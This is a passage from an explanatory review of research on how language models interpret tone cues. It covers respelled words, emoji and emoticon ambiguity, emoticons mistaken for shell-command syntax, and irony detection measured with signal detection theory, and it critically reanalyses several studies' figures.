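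Most of that improvement came from ordinary training on the labels, which reached 86.6% by itself. The word ratings added 0.6 percentage points, less than the typical variation between test runs, but they changed how Llama 2 explained its answers. The share of importance it gave to the repeated word rose from 0.20 to 0.35. This is close to GPT-4's 0.38, as expected, since Llama 2 was trained to imitate GPT-4's ratings. Wang and Dragut treat a larger share as a sign of better understanding, but a model that always gave the repeated word all the importance would get a perfect score.

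### The same tweet with one word respelled

Nguyen and Rosseel (2025), in *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter*, made the kind of comparison the review study lacked. They wrote 70 pairs of tweets that differed in the spelling of one word, such as "Oh how cool" and "Oh how cooool". They asked 217 people and 12 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to rate from 0 to 100 how formal each tweet was and how careful its writer seemed, and to guess the writer's age.

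The table shows how many points the average rating fell when the spelling changed.

| Change | Formality: people | Formality: GPT-5 | Carefulness: people | Carefulness: GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretching that imitates speech ("baaaad") | 47 | 38 | 32 | 55 |
| Stretching with no spoken equivalent ("funnnn") | 45 | 40 | 37 | 60 |
| Swapped letters ("certianly") | 30 | 33 | 50 | 72 |

Both people and GPT-5 rated stretched words as less formal than words with typing errors, but also less careless. GPT-5 was harsher about carelessness in general, and deducted about 23 more points than people did for either kind of stretching.

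GPT-5's average ratings had a correlation of 0.85 with people's, but a program that simply rated every unusual spelling near 0 and every standard one near 100 scored about 0.72. Nguyen and Rosseel therefore also checked whether the respellings that changed people's ratings most also changed the models' ratings most. The correlations were 0.58 for DeepSeek-V3.1, 0.52 for GPT-5 and 0.41 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers replaced the respelled words with invented ones, GPT-5's correlation fell to about zero, so it had evidently been responding to the particular spellings, not just to the presence of a strange word.

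These correlations come from prompts that showed both versions of a tweet and marked the word that differed. When the models saw each tweet alone, the correlations dropped to 0.10 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 0.17 for the other two. People always saw both versions, so it is unclear how consistent they would have been with single tweets. The lower figures may be closer to everyday use, because someone who writes "cooool" to a chatbot does not normally send "cool" alongside it.

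### A test for emotion and sarcasm

Controlled tests of how capitals and punctuation change a model's reading of tone are scarce. Nguyen and Rosseel did not ask about emotion or sarcasm, and their tweets did not vary in capitals or punctuation. *Dialogue Systems Can Generate Appropriate Responses without the Use of Question Marks?* (2023) changed only a final question mark, and found that including it raised the share of appropriate replies by 20–30%. Without the mark, the systems often failed to recognise questions, which is a problem of grammar more than feeling.

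Some tests assume that punctuation should have no effect. *Functionality learning through specification instructions* (2023) includes a sentiment test in which a model should give the same answer when the punctuation at the end of a sentence changes. A model that rated "yup." more negatively than "yup" would fail, although human readers react similarly to the full stop.

A better test would start with short messages whose writers had said what they felt and whether they were being sarcastic. Researchers would make several versions of each message, adding only capitals, a final full stop, an ellipsis or an exclamation mark. Each person would see one version of a message, and the model would get each version in a new conversation. Both would rate the writer's emotion and the likelihood of sarcasm, and researchers would calculate the effect of each marker:

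effect = rating with the marker − rating without it

Suppose an ellipsis after "Great, another meeting" raises people's average sarcasm rating from 60 to 75, while a model gives 75 to both versions. The model matches people on the version with the ellipsis, even though the ellipsis doesn't affect its rating. Researchers could detect this by comparing how much the ellipsis changes people's ratings and the model's. They could also split the people into two groups and measure how well the changes in one group's ratings predict the changes in the other's, which would show how much agreement to expect from a model.

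The test would need both sincere and sarcastic messages. If capitals raised a model's sarcasm ratings equally for both, much as the winking emoji did for human readers, they would not help the model tell the two apart.

### Emotional wording and the quality of answers

Researchers have also tested whether models answer better or worse when a prompt contains emotional language. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put sentences such as "I feel like crying over this mess" before questions on mathematics, medicine and other subjects. They tested Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2 with six emotions.

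Adding an emotional sentence usually changed accuracy very little. On school mathematics problems, accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the original result for all three models. A fourth model, GPT-OSS, was tested only on those problems and lost up to 1.8 points. On medical questions, replacing "I am angry" with "I am extremely angry" also made little difference. Results varied more on questions about social situations, but no emotion consistently raised or lowered accuracy.

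These findings do not measure how well models recognise emotion. A model could solve the arithmetic problem whether or not it recognised that the user was furious. Zhao and colleagues also trained a small program to choose which emotional sentence to put before each question. This gave more reliable gains than using the same emotion throughout, but the program chose emotions for their effect on accuracy, regardless of what any user felt.

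## How models read emoji and emoticons

An emoji adds a symbol with its own meaning, whereas capitals and stretched letters change how a word looks. A colleague who ends "Great, another meeting" with 🙄 has sent something close to a picture of their face. People often disagree about what such a picture shows, so any test that scores a model against human answers has to allow for that disagreement.

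### How much people disagree

In *"Blissfully happy" or "ready to fight"*, Miller, Thebault-Spieker and colleagues (2016) asked 304 people in the United States about 22 popular emoji of faces and people, shown without surrounding text. Phone makers draw their own versions of each emoji, so the researchers used the drawings of Apple, Google, Microsoft, Samsung and LG. Participants described each drawing and rated it from −5 (strongly negative) to 5 (strongly positive).

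Two people who rated the same drawing of an emoji disagreed 25% of the time about whether it was positive, neutral or negative. For example, 54% of participants rated Microsoft's smiling face with an open mouth and tightly closed eyes as positive, and 44% rated it as negative.

On average, two people's ratings of an emoji differed by 1.86 points when they saw the same drawing and only slightly more, 2.03 points, when they saw different companies' versions. For a few emoji, the device made a large difference. Participants described Google's "grinning face with smiling eyes" as "blissfully happy" and Apple's version as "ready to fight". These drawings are about ten years old, so these examples may no longer apply.

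Częstochowska, Gligorić and colleagues (2022), in *On the Context-Free Ambiguity of Emoji*, covered far more emoji. They collected 30 one-word descriptions of each of 1,289 emoji from people in the United States, then measured how far the descriptions of an emoji strayed from the most popular one:

variation = Σ *f*(*w*) × (1 − similarity of *w* to the most popular word)

Here *f*(*w*) is the share of people who chose the word *w*. The similarity comes from lists of numbers that represent how words are used, so "hot" counts as close to "fire". Sixteen emoji had a variation of zero because everybody chose the same word. For 55 others, the descriptions varied as much as words picked at random. People disagreed more about faces than about food or clothes, but much less than about signs of the zodiac.

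A message can be unclear even if its emoji has a low score. Everyone may call 🐍 a "snake", but a writer can use it to mean a treacherous friend or the programming language Python.

How people read emoji also varies with nationality and age. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual differences in emoji comprehension*, showed 24 emoji faces to 270 English and 253 Chinese adults, who chose one of six emotions for each. English participants chose "sad" for the sad faces 91–99% of the time, depending on which version of the emoji they saw, compared with 56–62% for Chinese participants. Accuracy on surprised, sad and angry faces also fell by about five or six percentage points per decade of age.

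"Accuracy" here means agreement with the emotion the researchers assigned to the emoji. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Chinese participants may have scored lower because they use some of these emoji differently. The Chinese participants did better than the English ones on the surprised, disgusted and angry faces from WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, but the statistical analysis did not show that the choice of platform explained the cultural gap.

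The evidence on gender is less consistent. Women in this study were two to five points more accurate than men on four of the six emotions. But in *Emojis Are Comprehended Better than Facial Expressions, by Male Participants* (Dalle Nogare, Cerri and Proverbio, 2023), men did better than women in a group of 96 students.

Even people who share a language and an app can interpret an emoji in nearly opposite ways. *Is there an intergenerational discrepancy in the comprehension and aesthetic preference regarding emoji usage?* describes a WeChat emoji that middle-aged and elderly people often read as "goodbye", while younger people often thought it meant the sender was speechless or even wanted to end the friendship.

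In *Understanding Emoji Ambiguity in Context* (2017), Miller, Kluver and colleagues studied 2,482 participants and found that they disagreed about as much over how to interpret emoji in messages as emoji on their own. Perhaps the words are often ambiguous in the same way. Someone who can't tell whether "Great, another meeting" is sarcastic may not know whether a grin after it is friendly.

### What a model has instead of the picture

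A text-only model receives an emoji as bytes grouped into tokens, not as a picture. The bytes are the same whichever phone the sender used, so the model cannot mistake Apple's old grinning emoji for a snarl, but it also cannot tell that a recipient might have. It has to learn what an emoji means from the text people have used it in.

Reading an emoji as text can lead a model to a different interpretation than looking at its picture. In *Emojis Decoded*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4, which received the emoji as text, and GPT-4V, a version that accepts images, whether each of 50 common emoji was positive, neutral or negative. The models disagreed on only two. One was the pleading face, which GPT-4 called positive because it associated the emoji with vulnerability and affection. GPT-4V called it negative, citing the frown, wide eyes and raised eyebrows. GPT-4's answer is probably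 closer to how people use the emoji.

*Geometric Patterns of Meaning* (2026) compares how four embedding models represent emoji. Embedding models turn text into lists of numbers, ideally with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Sentence-BERT, the oldest of the four, kept emoji entirely apart from words, while Qwen3-8B placed the fire emoji next to the English and Chinese words for fire. Newer models have evidently learned what many emoji depict, but this does not show that they can tell a friendly smile from a sarcastic one.

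### One sentence with two meanings

*EMODIS* (Huang, Yu and Yi, 2026) tests whether models can use context to work out what an emoji means. It pairs each of 1,000 sentences containing an ambiguous emoji with two contexts that lead to different interpretations. In "She posted a 💣 after the announcement", the emoji means explosive news if the context describes a shocking announcement, but a literal bomb if people were discussing military action. The model sees one context at a time and answers a question about the emoji in a word or short phrase.

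Huang and colleagues report two scores. Let *a* be 1 if the model answers correctly in the first context and 0 if it does not, and let *b* be the same for the second context. With *N* pairs of contexts:

per-question score = Σ (*a* + *b*) / 2*N*

per-pair score = Σ (*a* × *b*) / *N*

The per-pair score counts only pairs in which both answers are right. If a model ignored the context and always gave the emoji's most common meaning, and that meaning was right for one question in each pair, the model would score 50% per question and 0% per pair.

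People scored 90.6% per question and 88.5% per pair. The best of nine models, GPT-4, scored 75.2% and 58.8%. The benchmark divides contexts into four types, and the per-pair scores varied between them:

| | Timing of events | Topic | Culture | Social intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64.5% | 58.9% | 59.3% | 54.2% |
| Ernie Bot 4.0 | 54.2% | 54.3% | 56.8% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.1% | 48.3% | 55.1% | 28.5% |
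| DeepSeek-V3 | 36.4% | 40.3% | 41.6% | 27.6% |
| People | 88.3% | 92.7% | 84.9% | 89.3% |

The social intent questions are the most relevant to tone. They cover, for example, whether an emoji is playful or patronising, or whether a gesture shows sincere acceptance or dismissal. All nine models had their lowest per-pair scores on these questions, while people found them no harder than the other types. Gemini 2.5 had the largest drop, from 63.1% on timing to 28.5% on social intent.

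The gap between people and models is large, but it was measured under conditions that favour people. The researchers wrote each context to settle the meaning, and three reviewers checked that it did. Items that failed were revised or discarded. Ordinary messages often lack such a clear clue, as the 2017 experiment by Miller and colleagues suggests. The benchmark measures how well a model uses a decisive clue, and people's scores on it will be higher than their agreement about emoji in everyday messages.

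The model scores are also dated. GPT-4 is from 2023, DeepSeek-V3 is from 2024, and Gemini 2.5, the most recent of the nine, is from 2025. The open models that scored lowest are small for language models, with between 7 and 14 billion parameters.

### Do models cling to the usual meaning?

Huang and colleagues argue that models often choose an emoji's dominant meaning and don't change their answer when the context changes. They cite the gap between the two scores as evidence, but a gap would appear even if a model's mistakes were unrelated to dominant meanings.

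If GPT-4 had a 75.2% chance of answering each question correctly, whatever it answered to the other question in the pair, it would have about a 57% chance (0.752 × 0.752) of getting both right. The observed score was 58.8%.

Now suppose instead that GPT-4 fully understands some pairs and clings to one meaning in all the others. If *s* is the share it understands, its per-question score is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2, because it gets half the answers right in the remaining pairs. A per-question score of 75.2% then implies that *s*, which is also the per-pair score, is 50.4%. The same calculation can be made for the other models:

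| | Per question | Per pair | Per pair if mistakes are independent | Per pair if all mistakes come from clinging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.2% | 58.8% | 56.6% | 50.4% |
| Ernie Bot 4.0 | 71.8% | 52.5% | 51.6% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 68.2% | 48.0% | 46.5% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.5% | 36.7% | 34.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen-14B | 58.1% | 34.7% | 33.8% | 16.2% |
| LLaMA-13B | 49.8% | 21.3% | 24.8% | 0% |

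Five of the six models did slightly better on pairs than independent mistakes would predict, and all six did much better than purely defaulting to the dominant meaning would predict. The gap between the scores is therefore not evidence that models default to dominant meanings, but it does not rule this out. A model could default to one meaning in some pairs and get both answers wrong in others, and the two effects would partly cancel.

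Huang and colleagues have more direct evidence on whether models favour figurative readings, from three emoji: the red lantern, the performing arts masks and the hourglass. The correct answer was literal in 41 cases and figurative in 41. GPT-4 gave 47 figurative answers, only slightly too many, while LLaMA-7B gave 71. The tendency therefore looks much stronger in small models than in GPT-4, at least on these emoji.

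They also report a "context awareness" score, the share of pairs in which a model gave different answers to the two contexts. GPT-4 scored 0.406. But the two correct answers in a pair always differ, so if GPT-4 got 58.8% of pairs right, it must have given different answers in at least that share. The two figures cannot both be right for the same set of pairs, so the 0.406 score is poor evidence that GPT-4 ignored the context.

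GPT-4 also marked every model's answers, including its own, right or wrong by comparing them with the correct ones. There is little sign that this favoured GPT-4. People who graded a sample of the answers agreed with GPT-4's marks more than 90% of the time for every model, and gave GPT-4 almost the same per-pair score as it had given itself.

### Does GPT-4o see too much irony in emoji?

Zheng, Lyu and Luo (2025), in *Irony in Emojis*, compared the judgements of GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, with posts on the Chinese social network Weibo. They used about 8,700 posts that five Chinese postgraduates had rated for irony from 1 (not ironic) to 5 (strongly ironic), and scored each emoji by the average rating of the posts that contained it. The kiss emoji, for example, appeared in 27 posts, of which 23 were rated 1, two were rated 2 and two were rated 3, so its score was 1.22.

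The researchers showed GPT-4o a picture of each emoji and asked how likely it would be to use that emoji on social media to express irony. They converted its answers from an 11-point scale to the same range of 1 to 5. GPT-4o's average across 82 emoji was 2.21, compared with 1.73 for the Weibo posts. Zheng and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o rates emoji as more ironic than people do, possibly because its training data contained too many ironic uses.

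However, the Weibo score measures how ironic posts with the emoji are, while GPT-4o's rating measures how likely writers are to choose the emoji when they are being ironic.

The answers can be far apart. Suppose, for illustration, that people put a smirk in 40% of their ironic posts and 10% of their other posts. About 11% of the posts in the Weibo collection were weakly or strongly ironic, so 1,000 posts would include 110 ironic ones, 44 with a smirk, and 890 others, 89 with a smirk. Only a third of the posts with a smirk would be ironic, even though people often choose it for irony. A model with accurate estimates of these rates could still rate the smirk highly on the question it was asked.

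The Weibo score also depends on the irony of the whole post. If the words of a post are ironic, any emoji in it gets a high rating, even one that adds nothing to the irony.

The correlation between the two sets of scores, which avoids the problem of comparing averages from different questions, was 0.28. The emoji most common in ironic posts were therefore only slightly more likely to get high ratings from GPT-4o. Some of the mismatch may be noise, since some emoji appeared in few posts, and some may be cultural. GPT-4o explained that a smirk suits irony because it suggests the writer is not entirely serious, but one Weibo user had attached it to a post daring readers to test their psychological limits.

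Zhou and colleagues made a fairer comparison and apparently found the opposite. They used data from an earlier study in which people rated, from 1 to 7, how willing they would be to use each of 15 emoji for various purposes, and asked ChatGPT the same question. On average, ChatGPT's ratings for expressing irony were 1.49 points lower than people's, the largest gap for any purpose. The two comparisons used different models, emoji and human populations, so neither result disproves the other. Together they give no reason to think that models in general see too much irony in emoji.

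Zheng and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to answer as a man or woman of a given age. Gender made little difference, but the model's irony ratings tended to fall as the stated age rose. That fits the evidence that younger people use emoji more ironically, though nobody compared the ratings with those of real people of the same ages. GPT-4o could have produced the same pattern from a stereotype about older users.

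### ChatGPT as a labeller of emoji

Researchers often pay people to label what emoji mean. Zhou and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT could replace these people and concluded that it has the potential to do so. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4V, so the results are now dated.

The best evidence for their conclusion comes from simple questions. When GPT-4 labeled the 50 common emoji as positive, neutral or negative, it disagreed with people only on the flushed face. It called that emoji negative, citing embarrassment, while people called it neutral.

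GPT-4 did much worse at identifying why somebody had used an emoji. On 2,000 posts from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, it chose the same purpose as human labellers 49.0% of the time. Random guessing among the eight options would have matched about 12.5% of the time. GPT-4 did better on emoji that expressed a feeling (67%) than on those that adjusted the tone (49%) or strengthened a feeling already in the words (31%). In "thanks 🙏", for instance, people labelled the emoji as strengthening the gratitude, while GPT-4 labelled it as expressing gratitude.

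Zhou and colleagues consider GPT-4's alternative answers plausible, and the "thanks" example supports that view. But a researcher who replaced human labelers with GPT-4 would get different labels for half the posts.

They played down the gap in irony ratings for a similar reason, since the gap of 1.49 points on a seven-point scale is smaller than the typical standard deviation of people's ratings, 1.64. This shows that ChatGPT differs from the average person no more than individuals typically do. But averages over many people vary much less than individual ratings, so a consistent gap of this size could still distort a study that relied on ChatGPT's ratings.

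Emoji affected how GPT-4 classified whole messages but hardly improved its accuracy. It classified 805 tweets as positive, neutral or negative, first with their emoji and then without. Removing the emoji changed its answer for 18% of the tweets, or about 146, but its accuracy, measured against the tweets' labels, fell only from 70.3% to 69.6%, a net loss of about six correct answers.

One of those tweets shows why matching the labels may not be the right goal. A user wrote that everyone knows vegetarianism is synonymous with wellness, then added an eye-rolling emoji. The official label was "positive". GPT-4 labeled the tweet "positive" without the emoji and "neutral" with it. The "neutral" label was counted as wrong, though it may have been the better reading.

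Emoji helped somewhat more with irony. GPT-4 correctly classified 81.2% of 405 tweets as ironic or not when the emoji were included and 77.0% when they were removed, a difference of 17 tweets. Labelling every tweet sincere would have been correct for 56.8%. GPT-4 recognised the irony in "So this week is just getting better and better" when a crying face followed it, but classified the words alone as sincere. In another tweet, it missed the irony with the emoji included and recognised it when they were removed.

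ChatGPT was less reliable about how particular groups use emoji. When Zhou and colleagues asked it to explain the slightly smiling face, it called the emoji friendly and missed the ironic meaning common in China. When they asked which emoji French users prefer, it relied on stereotypes and overlooked the fondness for hearts that earlier research had found. More specific prompts, such as ones mentioning Chinese pop culture, could bring out meanings that the models had missed. A model may have learned a local meaning and still fail to use it unless the conversation suggests who is writing.

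Choosing an emoji for a message is even harder to score, because there is rarely a single right answer. When asked which of 20 emoji the writer of an English tweet had used, GPT-4 was right 22% of the time, while a small program trained for the task was right 43% of the time. *EmoStance* (2026) describes an audit in which three people each chose an emoji for the same items from a list of 136. Their choices varied widely, so the audit compared the spread of their choices with that of four language models, and also sorted the emoji into nine broader groups. Some disagreements between people and models disappeared when similar emoji counted as the same answer.

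### Emoticons mistaken for commands

Emoticons can be confused with computer code because both use ordinary punctuation. An asterisk, for example, can be part of a winking face or stand for any file name in a command. A model that helps with programming must therefore distinguish marks at the end of a request that show a mood from those that belong to the instruction. Emoji mostly avoid this problem because each has its own character number.

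*False Friends in the Shell* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three models from American companies (GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and three from Chinese companies (GLM-4.6, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-V3.2). Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote programming requests with a blank at the end, and the researchers' software filled the blanks with emoticons that resemble code, producing 3,757 test cases. Each of the six models answered every case five times, giving 112,710 responses.

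In one case, a user asked GPT-4.1 mini to remove a temporary folder called .cache_temp and added the emoticon \*-) to be friendly. The model treated the emoticon as part of the folder's name. A folder with that name is unlikely to exist, so the command would probably delete nothing.

On average, 38.6% of the models' answers did not do what the user wanted, ranging from 34.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 43.8% for GLM-4.6. Jiang and colleagues call these answers confused. More than 90% of them were valid code, so a check for syntax errors alone would have missed them. Gemini 3 Flash, which judged the answers, classed about half of the valid but wrong ones as having broader effects than the user intended, or different ones.

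The 38.6% rate does not measure how often emoticons cause mistakes in ordinary use. Jiang and colleagues chose emoticons that look like code and told the model writing the requests to leave some details vague, so that the emoticon would appear where a file name or other object might go. They do not report how the models did on the same requests without emoticons, so some of the mistakes may come from the vague wording rather than the emoticons.

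On a sample of 210 requests, Jiang and colleagues told the models that the user often uses emoticons and not to mistake emoticons for code. The average confusion rate fell only from 42.0% to 41.6%. It fell for four models but rose for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-4.6. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the confusion lies deep in how models represent these symbols. But the warning would also have helped little if vague requests caused many of the mistakes, so the test leaves the cause open.

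In a survey by the same researchers, 14 of 60 software developers said they had used emoticons with coding assistants. A model that is unsure whether a symbol is a face or a file name can ask the user, but the six models asked for clarification in only 486 of the 112,710 responses, and 389 of those came from Claude Haiku 4.5.

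## Irony in short stories with a known context

A stranger who reads "Great, another meeting" does not know that the speaker has already had three meetings since Monday. A researcher can supply that context by putting the remark at the end of a short story, then change the story but keep the remark the same. If people or models interpret the remark differently, the change in context must be the reason. The researcher also decides what the characters know and want, so the remark usually has a correct interpretation.

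When the speaker is obviously sarcastic, good models from 2025 do about as well as people. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, which includes harder cases, models were better than people at working out what the speaker believed and wanted, but worse at deciding whether the remark was ironic.

### What the listener has to work out

Theory of mind is the ability to keep track of what other people believe, want and feel. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a friend near a closed window who says "It's a bit hot in here". Someone who considers what the friend wants will realise this is a request to open the window.

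Irony takes more steps to understand. In one story that Guo and colleagues used, Amy and Cathy sing badly in an opera, and Amy tells Cathy afterwards, "Tonight we gave a superb performance." Cathy must realise that Amy does not believe this, which takes first-order theory of mind (reasoning about what another person thinks). She must also realise that Amy expects her to notice, which takes second-order theory of mind (reasoning about what one person thinks another will think).

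Amy has no such expectation when she says the same thing to a strict director who might dismiss her, so the remark is a lie. Studies of children's irony comprehension often include lies too. *The Development of Mandarin-Speaking Children's Comprehension of Irony* gives the example of Simon, who tells his grandmother that he cleaned his room really well, not knowing that she has seen the mess. A child who had only learned to reverse cheerful remarks would mistake Simon's lie for irony.

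Two theories describe what an ironic speaker is doing. In Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's echoic theory, the speaker repeats a thought that somebody has had, or might have, to show contempt for it. Amy could be echoing the confident prediction Cathy made before the show. In Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig's pretence theory, the speaker pretends to be somebody naive enough to say the words sincerely, and relies on the listener to see through the act.

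The theories suggest different experiments. Adding Cathy's prediction to the story should make the irony more obvious if irony is an echo. If irony is a pretence, it should disappear when Amy talks to somebody who missed the show and cannot tell that she is pretending.

### Ten stories in fourteen versions

Guo and colleagues adapted ten stories from a brain-imaging study of irony. They wrote 14 versions of each, 140 in total, and kept the wording of each story's final remark the same. The table uses the opera story as an example. The others involve such things as a bad investment, a boring film and a fishing trip without any fish.

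| Change | Versions | Ironic? |
|---|---|---|
| How badly the show went | Grades 0 (long applause) and 1 (no major problems, polite applause) | No |
| | Grades 2 (Cathy sings off-key), 3 (both often do) and 4 (laughter and booing) | Yes |
| Surface cues | Quotation marks around "superb"; a line break before the remark; "however" before the bad news | Yes |
| Echo | Cathy predicts a superb performance beforehand | Yes |
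| Shared knowledge | The story states that both singers know they did badly | Yes |
| No shared knowledge | Amy speaks to Bob, who missed the show (two versions) | No |
| Lie | Amy speaks to the strict director (two versions) | No |

The last column follows from the totals in the paper's appendix, which lists 80 ironic stories and 60 others.

In an experiment conducted in Chinese, 300 native speakers each read 14 stories and answered five questions about each story on a seven-point scale. Ten model set-ups answered the same questions with probabilities from 0 to 1: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3, Grok 4, and DeepSeek-V3.1, which was tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do better.

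| Question | People | Models | Always giving the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the remark ironic? | 74.6% | 68.9% | 57.1% |
| Does the speaker believe things went well? | 90.0% | 96.7% | 85.7% |
| Does the speaker want the listener to believe it? | 73.2% | 83.6% | 57.1% |
| Will the listener believe it? | 76.2% | 82.3% | 57.1% |
| Does the speaker expect the listener to believe it? | 76.0% | 84.1% | 57.1% |

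The belief question is easier than its scores suggest. Things went badly in 120 of the 140 stories, so a program that always answered "no" would score 85.7%. People still made about three times as many mistakes on it as the models did.

### How a better judge can score lower

Accuracy depends on both how well a judge can tell ironic remarks from others and how readily the judge says "ironic". Guo and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate the two.

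Suppose every remark provides some amount of evidence for irony. The amounts for ironic remarks form a bell curve, and the amounts for other remarks form another of the same width, lower on the scale. The judge labels a remark ironic when the evidence exceeds a threshold. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres. A negative c means the judge readily labels remarks ironic.

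Researchers calculate both from the hit rate *H*, the share of ironic remarks that the judge calls ironic, and the false-alarm rate *F*, the share of other remarks that the judge calls ironic:

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

c = −½ × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Rearranging the formulas gives the rates from d′ and c:

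z(*H*) = d′/2 − c

z(*F*) = −d′/2 − c

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| d′ | 1.42 | 2.07 |
| c | −0.41 | −1.46 |
| z(*H*) | 1.12 | 2.50 |
| z(*F*) | −0.30 | 0.43 |
| Hit rate | 87% | 99% |
| False-alarm rate | 38% | 67% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest d′ of any model. It identified nearly all the ironic stories but also labelled 40 of the 60 non-ironic ones as ironic, so its accuracy was 71%, below the human 74.6%. A judge with a lower d′ can easily be more accurate if it has a more sensible threshold for calling a story ironic.

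Every model had a higher d′ than people did, but this is weaker evidence of superior ability than it seems, because missing a few stories can change d′ a lot. Judging from the published values, Gemini 2.5 Pro got all 80 ironic stories right. Because z(100%) is infinite, Guo and colleagues apparently counted this as 79.5 out of 80, a common correction. Grok 4 had the same number of false alarms but missed one ironic story, which lowered its d′ to 1.81. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had missed three, its d′ would have been 1.35, lower than people's. DeepSeek-V3.1, which had the lowest d′ of the models, missed one ironic story and would also have scored lower than people if it had missed a second.

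The calculation also assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested that assumption on three small models answering factual questions and found clearly unequal widths. If the same is true of irony, d′ depends partly on the threshold for answering "ironic", so it is less reliable for comparing judges with different thresholds. The difference in false-alarm rates does not depend on these assumptions. Every model had a rate of at least 67%, compared with 38% for people.

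### Which remarks the models wrongly called ironic

As the opera went from triumph to disaster, people's average irony rating rose gradually from 0.09 to 0.85. The models' ratings rose much faster. They averaged 0.38 at grade 1, where the show went smoothly and "superb" is at most an exaggeration, and 0.93 to 0.95 at grades 2 to 4.

Guo and colleagues call this premature saturation and treat it as a flaw. But they also count grade 2 as ironic, so the models gained points for being confident there, while people lost points for hesitating. At grade 2, Amy sang well and only Cathy went off-key, so it is debatable whether the remark is ironic. Amy could be teasing Cathy, being kind to her or thinking mainly of her own singing.

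Only 20 of the graded stories are at grade 0 or 1, so at least half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40 false alarms came from other stories, which involved lies or a listener who had missed the event. The share is probably much higher, since the models' average rating was fairly low even at grade 1. Most of the non-ironic stories are about somebody saying something untrue to a person who doesn't know it's untrue, so the 67% rate does not show how often a model would see irony in an ordinary sincere message.

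The models usually recognised what was happening in those stories. When the story said that Amy did not want the director to blame her, the models' rating of whether she wanted to be believed rose from 0.14 to 0.91, while people's rose from 0.25 to 0.75. Yet this barely affected the models' irony ratings. In the regression, the lie reduced the odds of irony by a factor of about nine for people but only 2.3 for the models. That would lower a model's rating of 0.94 to about 0.87.

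Guo and colleagues call this "intent-irony decoupling". The ironic stories appear to be exactly those in which the speaker does *not* want the listener to believe the remark, so reversing a model's answer about intent gives an answer about irony. By a rough calculation from their figures, this would be right 83.6% of the time on average, compared with 68.9% for the models' direct answers about irony, and would also be more accurate than people's direct answers. The models' answers about intent therefore contained most of the information needed to identify irony, but the models did not use it when rating irony.

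The wording of the prompt may have contributed. It told the models that if a speaker's words differ from their true attitude, the irony rating should be consistent with the ratings for belief and intent. A model could take this to mean that any such difference suggests irony, although the mention of intent should have discouraged that reading. The instructions for people told them only to read the stories carefully and answer the questions. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* points out that instructions and answer formats can affect comparisons between people and models.

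### Quotation marks, echoes and shared knowledge

Quotation marks around "superb" raised irony ratings more than a line break or the word "however" did. Guo and colleagues expected models to rely on such surface cues and concluded that they do. But the quotation marks affected people significantly more than the models, and the other two cues had similar effects on both. The models' ratings were already so high that quotation marks could hardly raise them, so the experiment cannot show whether models or people rely more on this cue.

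The test of the echoic theory has the same problem. Adding Cathy's prediction changed people's irony ratings in the expected direction but had little effect on the models' ratings. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the models do not process irony as an echo. But a model that already rates the remark at 0.94 can't rate it much higher, whether or not it processes irony that way.

The pretence theory had a fairer test, because it predicts lower irony ratings when the listener lacks the shared knowledge, and the models' ratings were high enough to fall. People's ratings fell clearly when Amy spoke to Bob, who had missed the show, but the models' ratings changed little. Together with the results for the lies, this is the best evidence that the models treated a clash between words and facts as irony even when the listener could not have noticed it.

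### Why other tests found human-level performance

For *Language models achieve human-level sarcasm detection*, Tamás, Lengyel and Ligeti-Nagy (2025) wrote 56 pairs of stories. The two stories in a pair end with the same remark, which is sarcastic in one and literal in the other. Sometimes a single word makes the difference, such as "slowly" instead of "quickly". Each story came with questions about what had happened and what the speaker meant, so the researchers could tell whether a wrong answer about sarcasm came from misunderstanding the story.

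| | Questions about the story | Questions about sarcasm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 95.6% | 93.3% |
| People | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| GPT-4 | 89.3% | 84.8% |

The gap between o3 and people was four answers out of 224 sarcasm questions. The human group was also small, and its members were proficient in English but not native speakers. They scored 71.4% on stories about work, where GPT-4 scored 89.3%. Tamás and colleagues suggest that some participants may not have known the rules or jargon in the stories about sports, and they decline to conclude that o3 outperformed people. Still, o3 seldom missed sarcasm in a clear story or mistakenly identified it in a literal one.

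The irony test by Strachan and colleagues is dated, since they collected the models' answers in 2023. It used 12 short stories, 50 people and 15 separate conversations with each model. GPT-4 did better than people, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B did worse. GPT-3.5 made no mistakes on sincere remarks but missed some ironic ones, the opposite of what Guo and colleagues found in newer models. So not all language models tend to see too much irony.

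The question in that test was whether the speaker believed what they had said. This is closest to the belief question in the Chinese experiment, on which the models also beat people. The two studies' results agree more than their headlines suggest, because "irony" referred to a different question in each.

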